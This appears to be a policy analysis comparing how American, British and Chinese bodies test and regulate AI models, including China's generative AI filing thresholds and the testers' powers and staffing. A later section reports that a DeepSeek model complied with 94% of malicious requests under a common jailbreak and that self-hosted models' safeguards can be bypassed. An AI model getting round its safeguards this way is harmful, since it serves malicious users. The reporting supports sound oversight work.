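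The CAC drafted the generative AI measures alone in April 2023, and its draft required everything a model produced to be true and accurate. Seven agencies, including the industry and science ministries and the economic planning agency, issued the final version, which was milder. It required companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it did not cover models that they did not offer to the public.

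A chatbot now needs more than an entry in the algorithm registry. Its developer must also complete a separate filing for generative AI, which in practice works as permission to launch:

1. The developer checks its training data. Under a technical standard of February 2024, it must not use a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. Reviewers must also read at least 4,000 items from the whole collection and find at least 96% acceptable.
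2. It builds a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which together cover 31 risks.
3. It puts at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
4. It tests refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a second set that it ought to answer.
5. It sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, which runs its own tests and passes the file to the national office. An app built on a model that has already been through this needs only a simpler registration.

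The 31 risks begin with content that threatens state power or "core socialist values". The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive services such as medicine. The limit on refusals is meant to prevent a chatbot from passing by declining to discuss politics at all. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so the model needs acceptable answers to them. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials had gone to companies' offices to question their models.

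The system has handled volume well. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025, so it doesn't appear to be blocking the technology. The standard became a national standard in 2025.

Officials are now trying to widen the idea of safety beyond content. In September 2025, the committee that wrote the standard published a new version of its AI safety framework, which covers loss of human control and the misuse of models for weapons, but companies do not have to follow it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, commits the state to better monitoring of AI risks and stronger safety supervision, but sets no test. The CAC's December 2025 draft on humanlike companions was more concrete. It would require providers to watch for emotional dependence and to have a person take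 over the conversation if a user talked of suicide. This would extend regulation from what a chatbot says to how it affects the user, though it still concerns a product that the public talks to.

### Demands, staff and supporters

| | United States: CAISSI | Britain: AI Security Institute | China: CAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Standards agency | Ministry for science and technology | Party and state regulator of online content |
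| May demand | Nothing | Nothing | Filings, test results, and explanations of training data and algorithms |
| If a company refuses | No test | No test | The CAC can order the service to stop |
| Staff | Scientists and evaluators, on about $10 million a year | More than 100 technical staff in 2025, on roughly eight times as much money | Content officials, helped by state technical institutes |
| Depends most on | The Commerce Secretary, the White House and developers | Ministers and developers | Party leaders, with economic ministries as a counterweight |

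The British institute has competed best for technical people. It has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, high for the civil service, and offers access to unreleased models, which few employers outside the AI companies can. American federal pay for most staff is capped at a little under $200,000, and the centre's future has looked uncertain since early 2025. The CAC's test requires few people who can probe a model for dangerous skills.

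The British and American bodies depend on developers' goodwill more than the table shows, because developers decide which models the testers see and how long before launch. Under its current remit, the American centre is also industry's main contact in the government and is supposed to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. That gives its testers a second reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

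### What each body tests

The remits seem to influence what the bodies test. When the American institute focused on safety, its main published work was the joint British-American tests of Claude and o1, which covered biology, hacking and software development. By March 2026 one of the centre's five listed aims was to track competition with China, and the others were about spreading and protecting American AI (NIST (2026)). Most of the model evaluations it published under that remit were of Chinese models. Its September 2025 report on DeepSeek measured how often the models repeated Communist Party narratives.

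Access to the models could also explain that pattern. Anyone can download DeepSeek or GLM-5.2 and publish what they find, while the centre gets American models under agreements with their makers. A centre with the old remit might have published just as little about the newest American models. The centre's list of dangers has also hardly changed under its three names. Its current page still puts cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons first, as "demonstrable risks". Loss of control over a model isn't on that list, although the guidance on incidents in training comes close to it.

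The Chinese case is clearer, and the evidence comes from the American centre's 2025 report. DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round safeguards), against 8% for the American models in the comparison. DeepSeek runs its chatbot in China under the filing system. A test built on banned keywords and lists of questions would not necessarily reveal this weakness, because it mostly examines how a model answers direct requests. The comparison is imperfect, since the centre tested the downloaded model without the filters that a Chinese company adds to its public service. But a criminal would download the model too, and, as NIST (2026) noted of GLM-5.2, people who run a model themselves can get round its safeguards.

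### Starting without powers

The best argument for beginning with voluntary testing is that nobody in 2023 knew what a good test was. A statute written that year might have locked in bad tests, just as the EU's computing threshold is already becoming outdated. Voluntary testers can drop a test when it stops being useful. Companies may also show more to a body that can't punish them. A legal right to documents would not have produced a faster result in 2025, when the American centre found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

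Voluntary arrangements can also lead to binding ones. Sean Cooksey, a lobbyist at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that industry still fears the June order's voluntary system will later become mandatory. Companies that expect this have a reason to cooperate now, while they can still influence the tests. Their cooperation helps with access, but the tests could end up suiting the firms that helped shape them.

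The case against weak bodies rests mostly on the American record since 2025. One administration renamed the centre twice, lost two directors, renegotiated its agreements and let its public reports lapse, all without a vote in Congress. Even the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to Trump, asks Congress in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* to authorise the centre in law to guard its mission "against political turnover". A weak body may also be useless when it matters. If a developer refused a test and launched a dangerous model the next day, neither the American centre nor the British institute could do anything except tell a minister.

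Britain's institute has no more legal power than the American one but has done far better, with steadier support from ministers and about eight times the money. At this stage, support seems to matter more than statutory powers, though it is also easier to withdraw. In China, the CAC had legal powers from the first day, but companies have since organised their data, filters and launch dates around its content test. Any test for dangerous capabilities will have to be added to a process that hundreds of services have already passed without one.
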